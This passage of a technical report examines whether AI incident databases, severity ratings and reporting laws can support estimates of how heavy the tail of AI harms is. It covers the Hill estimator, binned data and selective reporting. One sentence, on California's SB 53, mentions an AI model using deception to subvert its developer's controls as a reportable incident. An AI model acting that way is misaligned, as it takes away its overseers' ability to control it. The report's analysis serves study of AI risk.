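The dataset also has fields for the number of people affected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses them to show incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people were harmed or exposed to risk. These fields could be the closest thing to a numerical measure of severity for the whole AIID. But a flaw in a popular app can expose millions of people to risk without harming any, so only the number harmed measures severity. An analyst would also need to check whether a number comes from a report or is the model's estimate.

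### What amounts do the levels stand for?

A rating says more about size if its thresholds are known. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, published a detailed set with a survey in which experts estimated how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. The survey covered the ten original categories, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
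| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
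| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global loss of privacy |

Each of the three middle bands for financial loss spans a factor of 100. Level 3 includes losses of $2 million and $90 million, as well as the $25.6 million scam. There is also a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $30 billion fits neither. Property damage uses the same bands.

The band for level 4 physical harm is much wider. If it starts where level 3 ends, it runs from 100 casualties to 1 million, a factor of 10,000, so a fatal train crash and a war could have the same rating. Mylius cautioned that the levels also differ between categories. For example, a data breach that affects 2 million people is level 4 for privacy, and an accident that kills 500 people is level 4 for physical harm.

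Most of the other categories have no amounts. Level 4 for democratic norms, for example, is a breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover. Such descriptions can be used to rank incidents, but not to measure how much worse one is than another.

The tracker likely uses these thresholds for the ten original categories, but this is unconfirmed, and the survey has none for the three new ones. The survey credits its scale to work by CSET and Mylius, who built the tracker, and both scales have five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. In an earlier version of the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative said that it had added quantifiable criteria to CSET's work. The tracker also refers to a Harm Severity Framework, but its descriptions of the scale do not state the amounts. Converting the tracker's ratings into dollars or deaths would require the framework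 that the model used.

Even exact thresholds would not fit every kind of harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied quantified severity levels to ten cases in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. One case concerned psychological harm to chatbot users, with reported hospitalisations and deaths. That case reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, because distress and emotional dependence did not match the scale's descriptions and the scale had no way to combine categories. The tracker's new category for psychological harm may partly close this gap.

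The rating also depends on what counts as one event. Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok's image generator to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3, but that millions together would rate 4 or 5.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched its AI incidents monitor in 2023. The monitor crawls the web for media reports and classifies them automatically, whereas the AIID's editors review submissions. Users can filter the results by type of harm, such as death, physical injury or psychological harm, but these types don't show how much harm occurred.

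The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposes a verbal scale with three rising levels of actual harm (AI incident, serious AI incident and AI disaster) and two of potential harm (AI hazard and serious AI hazard). Separating actual from potential harm avoids the main flaw of CSETv0, in which a near miss can share a level with a death. But three levels of actual harm give even less information about its size than the tracker's five.

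Entries in the monitor don't reliably correspond to separate events. When Mengesha and colleagues ran their self-harm search on it, limited to incidents in the United States, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that combined many cases, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Anyone who fitted a tail to the raw entries would therefore mostly be counting news stories. The researchers also had to assemble the data in batches, because the monitor allows downloads of only 100 results at a time.

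The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is closer to the AIID. Wei and Heim describe both as voluntary databases that collect and filter public submissions. Hoffmann and Frase noted in 2023 that AIAAIC offered high-level structured information and had announced work on a harm taxonomy, but neither study describes a field for amounts. The two databases contain very different numbers of incidents, probably because they define harm and collect cases differently. Merging them would therefore create a new threshold problem as well as duplicates.

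### Crash reports for automated vehicles

US crash reports have a much clearer unit. Under a 2021 order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the data. Mengesha and colleagues include vehicle crash filings among the authoritative sources that analysts can use to read the amount of harm directly.

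That is true of the number of crashes, but less so of their severity. The published files describe harm mainly by the highest injury level that anyone alleged in the crash, not by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage, so a crash with one serious injury can look the same as a crash with five. Physical limits also keep most single crashes small. Even a perfect record of single crashes would give little information about an error that affects a whole fleet at once, and none about fraud or cyberattacks.

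### What the law requires companies to report

Voluntary databases lack a known threshold above which every incident should be on record. A legal duty to report could supply one, but current AI laws do so only in part, and the reports filed under them are not public.

The EU AI Act creates two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities, and Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 55 was to apply from August 2025 and Article 73 from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay much of the high-risk regime. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no authority has to combine these reports or share them with the public.

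Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is a clear threshold, but Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable test for "serious harm". Two companies could use different thresholds, and an analyst would not know what either threshold was.

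California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for some incidents. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident passes the threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Other incidents can qualify with less harm. The theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, qualifies if it leads to any death, injury or property damage. A model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls can qualify without any confirmed harm. A complete file of SB 53 reports would therefore mix events selected for size with events selected for type, and an analyst would have to separate them.

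The high thresholds would also leave very few losses to analyse. If γ were 1, only about one in 1,000 incidents that cost more than $1 million would cost more than $1 billion. The thresholds don't match the level boundaries of the MIT survey scale either. An incident with more than 50 casualties can be rated level 3 or higher, and $1 billion falls inside level 4, so a rating alone can't show whether an incident passed the legal threshold.

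New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both state laws apply to only a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the reports to be published. Wei and Heim also count China's 2023 rules for generative AI as a reporting mandate, but those rules concern illegal content and set no threshold for the size of the harm.

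The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, has a more useful design. Its criteria for a major computer incident include a financial impact above €100,000, more than 100,000 affected clients, and an outage of more than 24 hours. Firms must also combine related incidents with the same root cause. A similar rule for AI, with one threshold for each type of harm, would give a tail estimator a known lower cutoff and a clearer definition of a single event. Researchers would still need access to the amount of harm in each incident.

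### Which sources could support a tail estimate?

No AI source has all three of public amounts, a known threshold and a consistent unit of event. For deaths, the CSETv1 counts are the best starting point, and an analyst could extend them to the incidents that CSET never annotated. For money, the analyst would have to build a new list from the reports attached to the AIID. Before reading any amounts, the analyst could sensibly choose one type of loss, such as money stolen through fraud, set a floor of perhaps $1 million, and decide how to treat campaigns. That would fix the unit and the scale, but the analyst still would not know how many losses above the floor never reached the news.

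| Source | Amounts | Known reporting threshold | Clear unit of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, main records | Only in the attached reports | No, editors judge each case | Mostly, but campaigns and their parts can both have records |
| CSETv0 | Deaths yes or no, cost if reported | No | Same as AIID |
| CSETv1 | Numbers killed and injured | No | Same as AIID |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Ratings, plus numbers of people affected | No | Same as AIID |
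| OECD monitor | Type of harm only | No, depends on media coverage | No, many duplicates and combined stories |
| AIAAIC | None described | No | Differs from AIID |
| US automated-vehicle crash reports | Highest injury level | Yes, set by federal order | Yes, one crash |
| EU AI Act reports | Not public | Partly, "serious" has no number | Individual incidents, no rule for combining them |
| California SB 53 reports | Not public | Yes for catastrophic harm, other triggers differ | A single incident, no rule for combining several |
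| New York RAISE Act reports | Not public, from 2027 | Catastrophic harm and certain security events | No reports yet |

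## Can a tail index be estimated from severity ratings?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of every incident in the AIID, so its ratings are easier to obtain than dollar losses and most death counts, which an analyst has to extract from the underlying reports. A tail index can't be estimated from these ratings if they only rank the incidents. If each level stands for a known range of amounts, an estimate is possible in principle, but the ranges in the published versions of the scale are so wide that three or four wrong ratings can change the estimate completely.

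### Why an order has no tail index

An incident with a rating of 4 is worse than one with a 3, but an ordinal scale leaves open how much worse. To see why that matters, take a loss X with an exact Pareto distribution, P(X > x) = x^(−1/γ) for x above 1. Changing the unit from dollars to euros multiplies every loss by a constant and leaves γ as it was. Changing the scale of measurement is different. Each measure in the table puts the incidents in exactly the same order as X does:

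| Severity measure | Exceedance probability | Tail index | Type of tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | P(X > x) = x^(−1/γ) | γ | Pareto |
| X² | P(X² > x) = P(X > √x) = x^(−1/(2γ)) | 2γ | Pareto |
| log X | P(log X > y) = P(X > e^y) = e^(−y/γ) | 0 | Gumbel |
| 1 − 1/X | P(1 − 1/X > 1 − s) = P(X > 1/s) = s^(1/γ) | −γ | Weibull |

A list that gives only the order of the incidents fits different values of the tail index γ equally well, so no estimator can recover γ from it, however robust the estimator or long the list.

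The Hill estimator can be computed from severity ratings, but the result depends on how the levels are labelled. Suppose ten incidents are rated 5 and the next highest is rated 4. With k = 10, the estimate is log(5/4), or 0.22. If the scale's designers had labelled its levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the estimate for the same incidents would be log(10), or 2.30. With k = 9, the threshold is also a top-rated incident, so the estimate is zero under either set of labels.

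According to the release note *Incident Tracker* (2025), the tracker replaced its 0–10 severity scale with a 1–5 scale in June 2025, and the tool then reclassified every incident. If the ten most severe incidents had scored 10 on the old scale and the next had scored 9, the Hill estimate would have been 0.11.

Most estimators for all three types of tail subtract one severity from another and then take a ratio or a logarithm. Hundreds of incidents share the same rating, so many of these differences are zero, which leaves the formula undefined.

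The top level also imposes a limit unrelated to the harm, since an incident a thousand times worse than another 5 still cannot get a 6. Strictly, these ratings have no γ, not even the negative one that a general estimator might be expected to report. In a large enough collection the worst rating is always 5, so the maximum does not converge to any of the limiting distributions of extreme value theory. Limits of this kind can badly distort an estimate, as when capping three Danish fire claims drove Ghosh's non-robust estimate to −1.62.

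### When each level is a range of amounts

If level 3 means a loss of $1 million to $100 million and level 4 means a larger one, the ratings are coarsely rounded amounts, which statisticians call binned data. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (Virkar and Clauset, 2014) shows how to fit a Pareto tail to such data by maximum likelihood, using only the number of observations in each range.

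Let b(1) be the lowest boundary in the fit, b(2) the next, and so on. In a Pareto tail, an incident above b(1) falls between b(i) and b(i+1) with probability

p(i) = [b(i)/b(1)]^(−1/γ) − [b(i+1)/b(1)]^(−1/γ)

If the top level has no upper limit, the last term is zero. The analyst multiplies the logarithm of each p(i) by the number of incidents in that range, sums the results, and chooses the γ that gives the largest total. Virkar and Clauset estimate the power in the density, which equals 1 + 1/γ, so their results must be converted to γ. In their simulations with 10,000 observations, this method was more accurate than fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes.

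With only two ranges, the answer is a short formula. If N incidents reach one boundary and M of them reach another that is 100 times higher, then M/N estimates 100^(−1/γ), and

γ̂ = log(100) / log(N/M)

The following counts are invented. The confidence intervals come from the exact binomial distribution of M.

| Incidents that reach $1 million | Incidents that reach $100 million | Estimate of γ | 95% confidence interval |
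|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.9 |

If three of the four largest incidents are rated one level too high, correcting them lowers the estimate from 2.00 to 1.25. The probability that an incident above a high threshold exceeds it a thousandfold then falls from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 250. If the fourth is also rated one level too high, the estimate drops to zero. The intervals account for chance variation in which losses happen to be large, but not for rating errors.

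Robust estimators don't help here. They work by comparing a suspicious observation with the pattern of the others, and two counts form no pattern.

### How much information the ranges lose

Virkar and Clauset also give a standard error for ranges that grow by a constant factor. Comparing it with the Hill estimator's shows how many more incidents an analyst needs to be as precise as with exact amounts:

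| True γ | Tenfold ranges | Hundredfold ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 times as many | 118 times as many |
| 1 | 1.5 times as many | 4.6 times as many |
| 2 | 1.1 times as many | 1.5 times as many |

Wide ranges do little harm when the tail is extremely heavy, because many incidents still reach the higher levels. At γ = 0.5, however, only one incident in 10,000 exceeds the first hundredfold range, so nearly all incidents have the same rating and the counts contain almost no information about γ. These figures are for large samples. Virkar and Clauset found an additional bias when the fitted part of the tail covers few ranges, and in their simulations it made estimates of γ slightly too low.

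Coarse ranges also make it harder to tell whether the tail is Pareto-type. Virkar and Clauset drew samples from a log-normal distribution with σ = 2 and checked whether a goodness-of-fit test rejected a Pareto tail. On average, the test rejected it only in samples of more than about 300, and wider ranges required larger samples.

Such a test is impossible with two ranges because one value of γ always reproduces both counts exactly. Suppose losses follow that log-normal distribution and 10% exceed $1 million. About one in 5,900 losses then exceeds $100 million, and in a very large sample the formula gives a γ of 0.72, although the true value is 0.

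### The financial ratings in the MIT tracker

Giudici and colleagues used an export of the tracker dated 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of its 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1. That leaves at most 332 with a rating of 2 or more, including ten with a 5. The total may be a little lower than 332 because the export also contains some ratings of 0.

To turn these counts into a tail index, an analyst needs the dollar boundaries of each level, and at least three versions exist. In the expert survey that supplied the thresholds in the previous section, level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain this gap in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the full study behind that survey. Level 5 originally started at $10 billion, but experts who tried out the questionnaire found this too low compared with the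 other levels. The researchers raised it to $100 billion and decided against adding a sixth level, which would have made the survey more demanding. In the third version, from Thompson's slides *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, level 4 extends to $100 billion.

The tracker probably uses the original $10 billion, because Saeri and colleagues made their change for the survey, but its public descriptions don't confirm this. The choice affects the estimate less than one might expect. From $10,000, where level 2 starts, to $10 billion is a factor of a million, so

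γ̂ = log(1,000,000) / log(332/10) ≈ 3.9

With a boundary of $100 billion, the result is 4.6. If fewer than 332 incidents reached level 2, both figures would be higher.

Neither figure is believable. Published estimates for cyber losses, which are already very heavy-tailed, correspond to a γ of 1.4 to 1.7. A γ of 3.9 would mean about one in six incidents costing more than $10 billion costs more than $10 trillion.

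More likely, some or all of the ten ratings do not represent documented direct losses above $10 billion. Ten such losses would total at least $100 billion, which would be hard for anyone who follows AI incidents to miss. The model may have treated a temporary fall in share prices as a direct loss, or an estimate for a whole industry as the cost of one incident. Missing reports of small losses could also raise the estimate, but they would not explain the ten ratings above $10 billion.

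Giudici and colleagues do not name the ten incidents, but anyone can look up individual ratings on the tracker's website, where the MIT AI Risk Initiative lets users filter incidents by severity. The ten are not evidence of a heavy tail until someone has checked their ratings against the source reports. If nine of them belonged in levels 2 to 4, the estimate with a $10 billion boundary would fall from 3.9 to 2.4. If all ten did, the analyst would have to use the boundaries at $1 million and $100 million, and the study does not report how many incidents reached those.

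### How accurate are the ratings?

In the earliest published check, from April 2025, Mylius compared some of the tool's ratings with human judgments and estimated that around 20% of incidents had severity ratings that differed from the human ones by one or two points. A few differed by much more, in some cases because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. Disagreement was more common in categories defined in words than in those defined by amounts, so ratings of financial harm may be somewhat more reliable.

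At the time, the tracker still used a scale of 0 to 10. One or two points on that scale was a smaller step than one or two levels on the current scale, so the 20% figure does not carry over directly. If the current scale uses the survey's boundaries, moving a financial loss between levels 2 and 3 can change its apparent size a hundredfold.

Small errors in both directions can partly cancel out. Suppose 400 incidents reach $10,000, 40 reach $1 million and 4 reach $100 million, so that γ = 2. Now suppose 10% of the incidents in each range are mistakenly rated one level too high and another 10% one level too low, except that none moves up from the top range and none enters from below $10,000. About 72 incidents then appear to reach $1 million and 7 to reach $100 million. Both counts nearly double because the lower ranges contain more incidents, so more move up than down across each threshold.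 The ratio between the counts is still about ten, so the average effect on γ is small.

Gross errors are more dangerous. If the model gave a 5 to one in every 117 incidents that deserve a 1, those errors alone would produce about ten top ratings. A check of a few dozen incidents would probably miss an error that rare.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of each incident for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus ratings, which served as the standard for the models.

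The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on harm severity, which the study classes as "Fair". Several models agreed with the consensus at least that closely without any change to their instructions.

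On other pages of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". The pilot supports this, but a kappa of 0.31 is a low standard to match. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because a consensus reached after discussion is probably less erratic than one reviewer's first impressions. However, kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most ratings, if nearly all the ratings are the same. That may well have happened here, because each incident was rated for ten types of harm and most were absent.

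Agreement on the highest severity levels matters most for a tail estimate, but the pilot provides little evidence about it. The team selected the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, without aiming for a spread of severity. The pilot report also warns that language models' ratings sometimes cluster in a narrow part of a scale, which would leave too few incidents at the top.

The same incident can also get a different rating when it is classified again. In repeated runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, with an average self-consistency of 94% across all the classifications tested, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 69%. The team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, so the counts of 1,166 and 10 may soon be out of date.

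A larger validation study is planned but has not appeared. In November 2026 the tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, still stated that no systematic validation was complete.

### What ordinal measures describe instead

Some researchers accept that the distances between severity levels are unknown and look for measures that need only the order. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, but disagree about how much worse. Its metric, AIH, is related to the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality.

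To calculate it, the analyst sorts the severity levels and plots each level's rank, divided by the number of levels M, against the share of cases at or below that level. AIH is the area under the resulting line. A level of rank r adds a strip whose width is its share of cases and whose average height is (r − ½)/M, and adding up the strips gives

AIH = (average rank − ½) / M

Unlike the Hill estimator, AIH gives the same result when the levels are renamed. But averaging ranks treats the unknown distances between adjacent levels as equal, although Vei and colleagues present AIH as a way to avoid assuming distances.

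They applied it to 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository. They ranked the groups harmed, such as investors, workers or vulnerable people, rather than the incidents. Political and physical harms scored highest. This result concerns which groups bear each type of harm, and would be the same if every incident had been ten times as severe.

Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to the tracker's own ratings, which take six values from 0 to 5. They combined the direct, indirect and inferred ratings using Lorenz zonoids, which extend inequality curves to several variables. For each type of harm, they counted the incidents at each rating from 1 to 5 and measured how unevenly the incidents were spread over those levels. The table shows four of the ten types. The average ratings follow from the AIH formula.

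| Type of harm | AIH, direct ratings | Average direct rating | Concentration (relative distance-Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

Environmental harm has the lowest average rating and the highest concentration. The tracker's severity page, also by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lists only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1, so nearly all the incidents are at one level. If every direct, indirect and inferred rating were at that level, the most uneven distribution possible over five levels, the index would be about 0.462, almost exactly the value for environmental harm.

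The index also does not depend on which severity level the incidents are in. If every environmental rating of 1 became a 5 and every 5 became a 1, the index would not change. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, but they suggest that the most concentrated categories may deserve a closer look when setting priorities. The value for environmental harm is high because the records show almost no damage, which is a poor reason to prioritize it.

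A heavy tail means that a few of the worst incidents are far larger than the others, and this difference disappears when they all get the same rating. Even with exact dollar amounts, a measure of inequality would not show whether the tail is heavy. A Pareto distribution with tail index γ between 0 and 1 has a Gini coefficient of γ/(2 − γ). A log-normal with σ = 2 has a Gini coefficient of 0.84, the same as a Pareto distribution with γ = 0.91, although the log-normal's tail index is 0.

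### Recording a range for each incident

An intermediate option between an exact amount and a rating is to record the lowest and highest amounts that the reports support. Mengesha and colleagues do something similar for their self-harm study. Their script uses a language model to give each matching AIID entry a minimum and maximum number of cases, then adds up the ranges.

Such ranges fit easily into the method of Virkar and Clauset. For a range from a to b, both above the threshold u, the probability that a loss falls within it is (a/u)^(−1/γ) − (b/u)^(−1/γ). This has the same form as p(i), except that each incident has its own boundaries. The same likelihood can also include exact values, so a loss that a court has fixed to the dollar can be used alongside one that a newspaper put at "tens of millions".

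The ranges can often be much narrower than the levels of a rating scale. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when experts have to estimate a quantity and their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. In the survey's version of the scale, financial ratings of 2, 3 and 4 each span a factor of exactly 100. With a γ of 1, an analyst would need about a third as many incidents with tenfold ranges as with hundredfold ones.

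The ratings would still be useful for deciding which reports to read. Someone looking for losses above $1 million could start with every incident that has a direct financial rating of 2 or more, which allows for ratings that are one level too low. In the June 2026 export that is at most 332 incidents, few enough for two people to read independently and compare their findings.

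## What do missing and faulty reports do to the estimate?

Reading the reports behind the ratings can give an analyst better loss figures, but only for incidents that someone reported. A record can omit incidents and can contain entries that are false, duplicated or not single events. A robust estimator may limit the effect of a few faulty entries, but it can't correct for selective reporting, which can make the estimate wrong even when every recorded loss is accurate.

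### How selective reporting changes γ

Random gaps in the record do not bias the estimate. If every AI loss above $1 million had the same 10% chance of reaching a database, there would be fewer recorded losses, but they would have the same tail index as all losses. The estimate can be biased when a loss's chance of being recorded depends on its size.

Suppose that it grows like size to the power δ. With δ = 0.5, a loss 100 times as large is ten times as likely to appear in the record. In a Pareto-type tail, the density of losses of size x falls like x^(−1/γ − 1). Multiplying by x^δ gives the density of the recorded losses:

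x^(−1/γ − 1) · x^δ = x^(−(1/γ − δ) − 1)

This is another Pareto tail, but its Pareto exponent is 1/γ − δ instead of 1/γ. The tail index of the record is therefore

γ(recorded) = 1 / (1/γ − δ)

If the true γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.5, the exponent drops from 2 to 1.5 and the record has a γ of 0.67. An incident a thousand times the threshold then appears to have a probability of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in a million.

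Down-weighting can't correct this bias, because the whole sample has shifted. The recorded losses fit a Pareto distribution with γ = 0.67, so none of them looks improbable. The Hill estimator and its robust versions all converge to 0.67, and a longer record only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value.

The distortion stops at the loss size where reporting becomes complete, because the probability of reporting cannot exceed 1. If 10% of $1 million losses reach the record and δ = 0.5, reporting is complete from $100 million upwards. But with a true γ of 0.5, only about one in 1,300 recorded losses is that large, so a record of several hundred losses would probably contain none from the undistorted range.

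Nobody has measured δ for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters: someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged within its scope. If the chance of passing each filter grows as some power of the incident's size, δ is the sum of the exponents. For example, six filters with an exponent of 0.1 each give a δ of 0.6.

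Even the sign of δ is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers and to miss slow, diffuse harm, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes for years. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, suspect that deepfake impersonations are overreported, while harms that build up over time rarely qualify as single events. If the largest harms are mostly slow ones, δ could be negative. A δ of −0.5 would turn a true γ of 0.5 into 0.4, making the tail look too light.

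### Evidence from bank losses

Banking research gives some idea of how large the effect can be. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) studied two commercial databases of bank losses above $1 million, compiled from news reports, court filings and regulatory filings. It assumed that losses have a Pareto tail and that the chance of a loss being reported rises with its size along an S-shaped curve, and it estimated the tail and the curve together.

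The estimate of γ was 0.64 from one database and 0.66 from the other, and an $86 million loss had a 50% chance of appearing in each database. In the raw data, 1% of losses exceeded $302 million in one database and $388 million in the other. After the correction, 1% exceeded about $20 million.

The effect of size on reporting may be even stronger than they describe. Their formula gives a $5 million loss about a 10% chance of appearing and a $500 million loss about 80%, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.8 for small losses. But with that curve, the top 1% of recorded losses would start at about $110 million, far lower than in the raw data. If their steepness parameter is meant to divide the logarithm of the loss instead of multiplying it, that threshold rises to about $300 million and δ to about 1.25. Either way, a Pareto tail fitted to recorded losses of a few million dollars would have a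 γ above 1, which implies an infinite mean.

Such a correction would be difficult for AI losses. If the chance that a loss is reported is a pure power of its size, the record determines only the difference 1/γ − δ, not either value separately. The bank data separate the two only because the reporting curve levels off among the largest losses and the model assumes the curve's shape. When de Fontnouvelle and colleagues let the results vary between lines of business, they could not tell whether the losses or the reporting differed, and a few dozen AI losses would be unlikely to separate the two any better.

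*Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) looks for missing events by fitting one power law to articles that report two to ten deaths and another to articles that report more, then comparing the result with a single power law. The comparison reveals missing events only if the true death tolls follow a single power law, and it is an open question whether AI harm does.

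### Self-driving cars in California

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days, and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared monthly counts of these collisions with monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions.

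The correlation between the two series was 0.123. Shifting one by up to six months, to allow for late news coverage, raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion", by the level and trend of the counts. The phases matched in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (κ = 0.062). After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the AIID series rose slightly as press coverage increased.

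Given these results, the AIID is a poor guide to how often self-driving cars crash. The results don't show whether it over-represents severe crashes, because both series are counts. A low correlation can arise even if selection doesn't depend on severity. If each collision had the same one-in-ten chance of entering the AIID, and monthly collisions followed a Poisson distribution, the expected correlation would be √0.1, or about 0.32, and γ would be unaffected.

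The two series also cover different events, because the AIID includes incidents from outside California. The study reports an overlap of 85 months, but its dates span only 74, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

A researcher could estimate δ by matching individual AIID crashes with their mandatory reports. If 2% of collisions with $10,000 of damage had a match, and 20% of those with $1 million did, δ would be log(10)/log(100), or 0.5. The study's severity ratings are unsuitable for this because the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 are both rated below "Severe".

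### When the largest losses are missing

A record can also lack its very largest losses, perhaps because a company settled a lawsuit confidentially or a government kept a security failure secret. Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, worked out how this affects the Hill estimator. If the m largest values are missing and the analyst uses the k largest of the rest, the average estimate for a Pareto tail is about

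γ · [1 − (m/k) · log(1 + k/m)]

With ten values missing and a true γ of 0.5, this gives:

| k | Average Hill estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 0.46 |

The Hill plot rises smoothly with k and has no level stretch. A single exaggerated loss instead makes the curve start high and fall.

If the analyst knows how many of the top losses are missing, the trimmed Hill estimator solves the problem, since it doesn't need their sizes. Usually the number missing, m, is unknown, so Zou and colleagues fit the whole curve and estimate m and γ together, allowing for tails that are only roughly Pareto.

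In tests on 200 Pareto samples of 500 observations with γ = 2, after the 50 largest values were removed from each, the method estimated the number of missing values accurately but tended to put γ too low, especially at small k. On 500 exponential observations with nothing missing, it correctly found few or no missing values but gave a γ of about 0.3, where the true value is 0. A later method, in *Layered Hill estimator for extreme data in clusters* (2024), uses clusters of extreme values and did better than the ordinary Hill estimator in simulations with missing extremes.

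Zou and colleagues also analysed 125 earthquakes that each killed at least 1,000 people between 1900 and 2014. The method estimated that 15 to 20 of the largest values were missing and that the Pareto exponent was 0.25 to 0.3, equivalent to a γ of 3.3 to 4. When they deleted the ten deadliest earthquakes, the estimated number of missing values correctly rose by about ten.

But the world is unlikely to have overlooked 15 earthquakes deadlier than any on the list. Death tolls probably stop following the Pareto pattern near the top. Zou and colleagues mention physical limits and better rescue techniques as possible reasons. The method can detect a shortage of very large values, but not whether the events were concealed or never happened. For AI, concealed disasters would mean the risk is greater than the record suggests, whereas a physical or economic limit would mean it is smaller than a fitted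 Pareto tail suggests.

### Duplicates, allegations and composite entries

The OECD monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same event can create a second entry. If every incident had two entries and k were doubled, the Hill estimate would stay the same, but its calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of √2.

Duplicate entries change the estimate if larger events attract more follow-up articles, as they probably do. If the number of entries per event grows like size to the power δ, the Pareto exponent falls by δ, just as it does with selective reporting. Unlike a reporting probability, the number of entries can exceed 1, so this distortion can continue at every size. The analyst has to merge duplicates before fitting a model.

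Unit errors can be enormous, as the ten-loss sample showed, but they are easy to correct by checking the source. Allegations are harder to resolve. The AIID includes alleged harm, so an amount in a report may be what a plaintiff demanded rather than what anyone lost. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* warns that some facts, such as the number of people harmed, may be impossible to establish even when reporting is mandatory.

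When Li and colleagues classified 499 generative AI incidents, they assumed the worst case wherever the facts were unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This may be reasonable for sorting incidents by type of harm, but filling in missing amounts the same way would exaggerate the tail.

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues were stricter and excluded estimated losses and unsettled lawsuits. This keeps out inflated claims, but it may also keep out real losses at the top of the tail, since large cases can take years to settle.

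Composite entries, which combine many cases, can distort the estimate even when every fact in them is correct. Of the 12 AIID entries for 2025 in the chatbot self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite narratives. Mengesha and colleagues do not report how many of the 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations came from each entry, but the two largest composites appear to account for 10,000 to 110,000 of them, and the other entries for 14 to 25. If so, the two composites make up more than 99.8% of the count.

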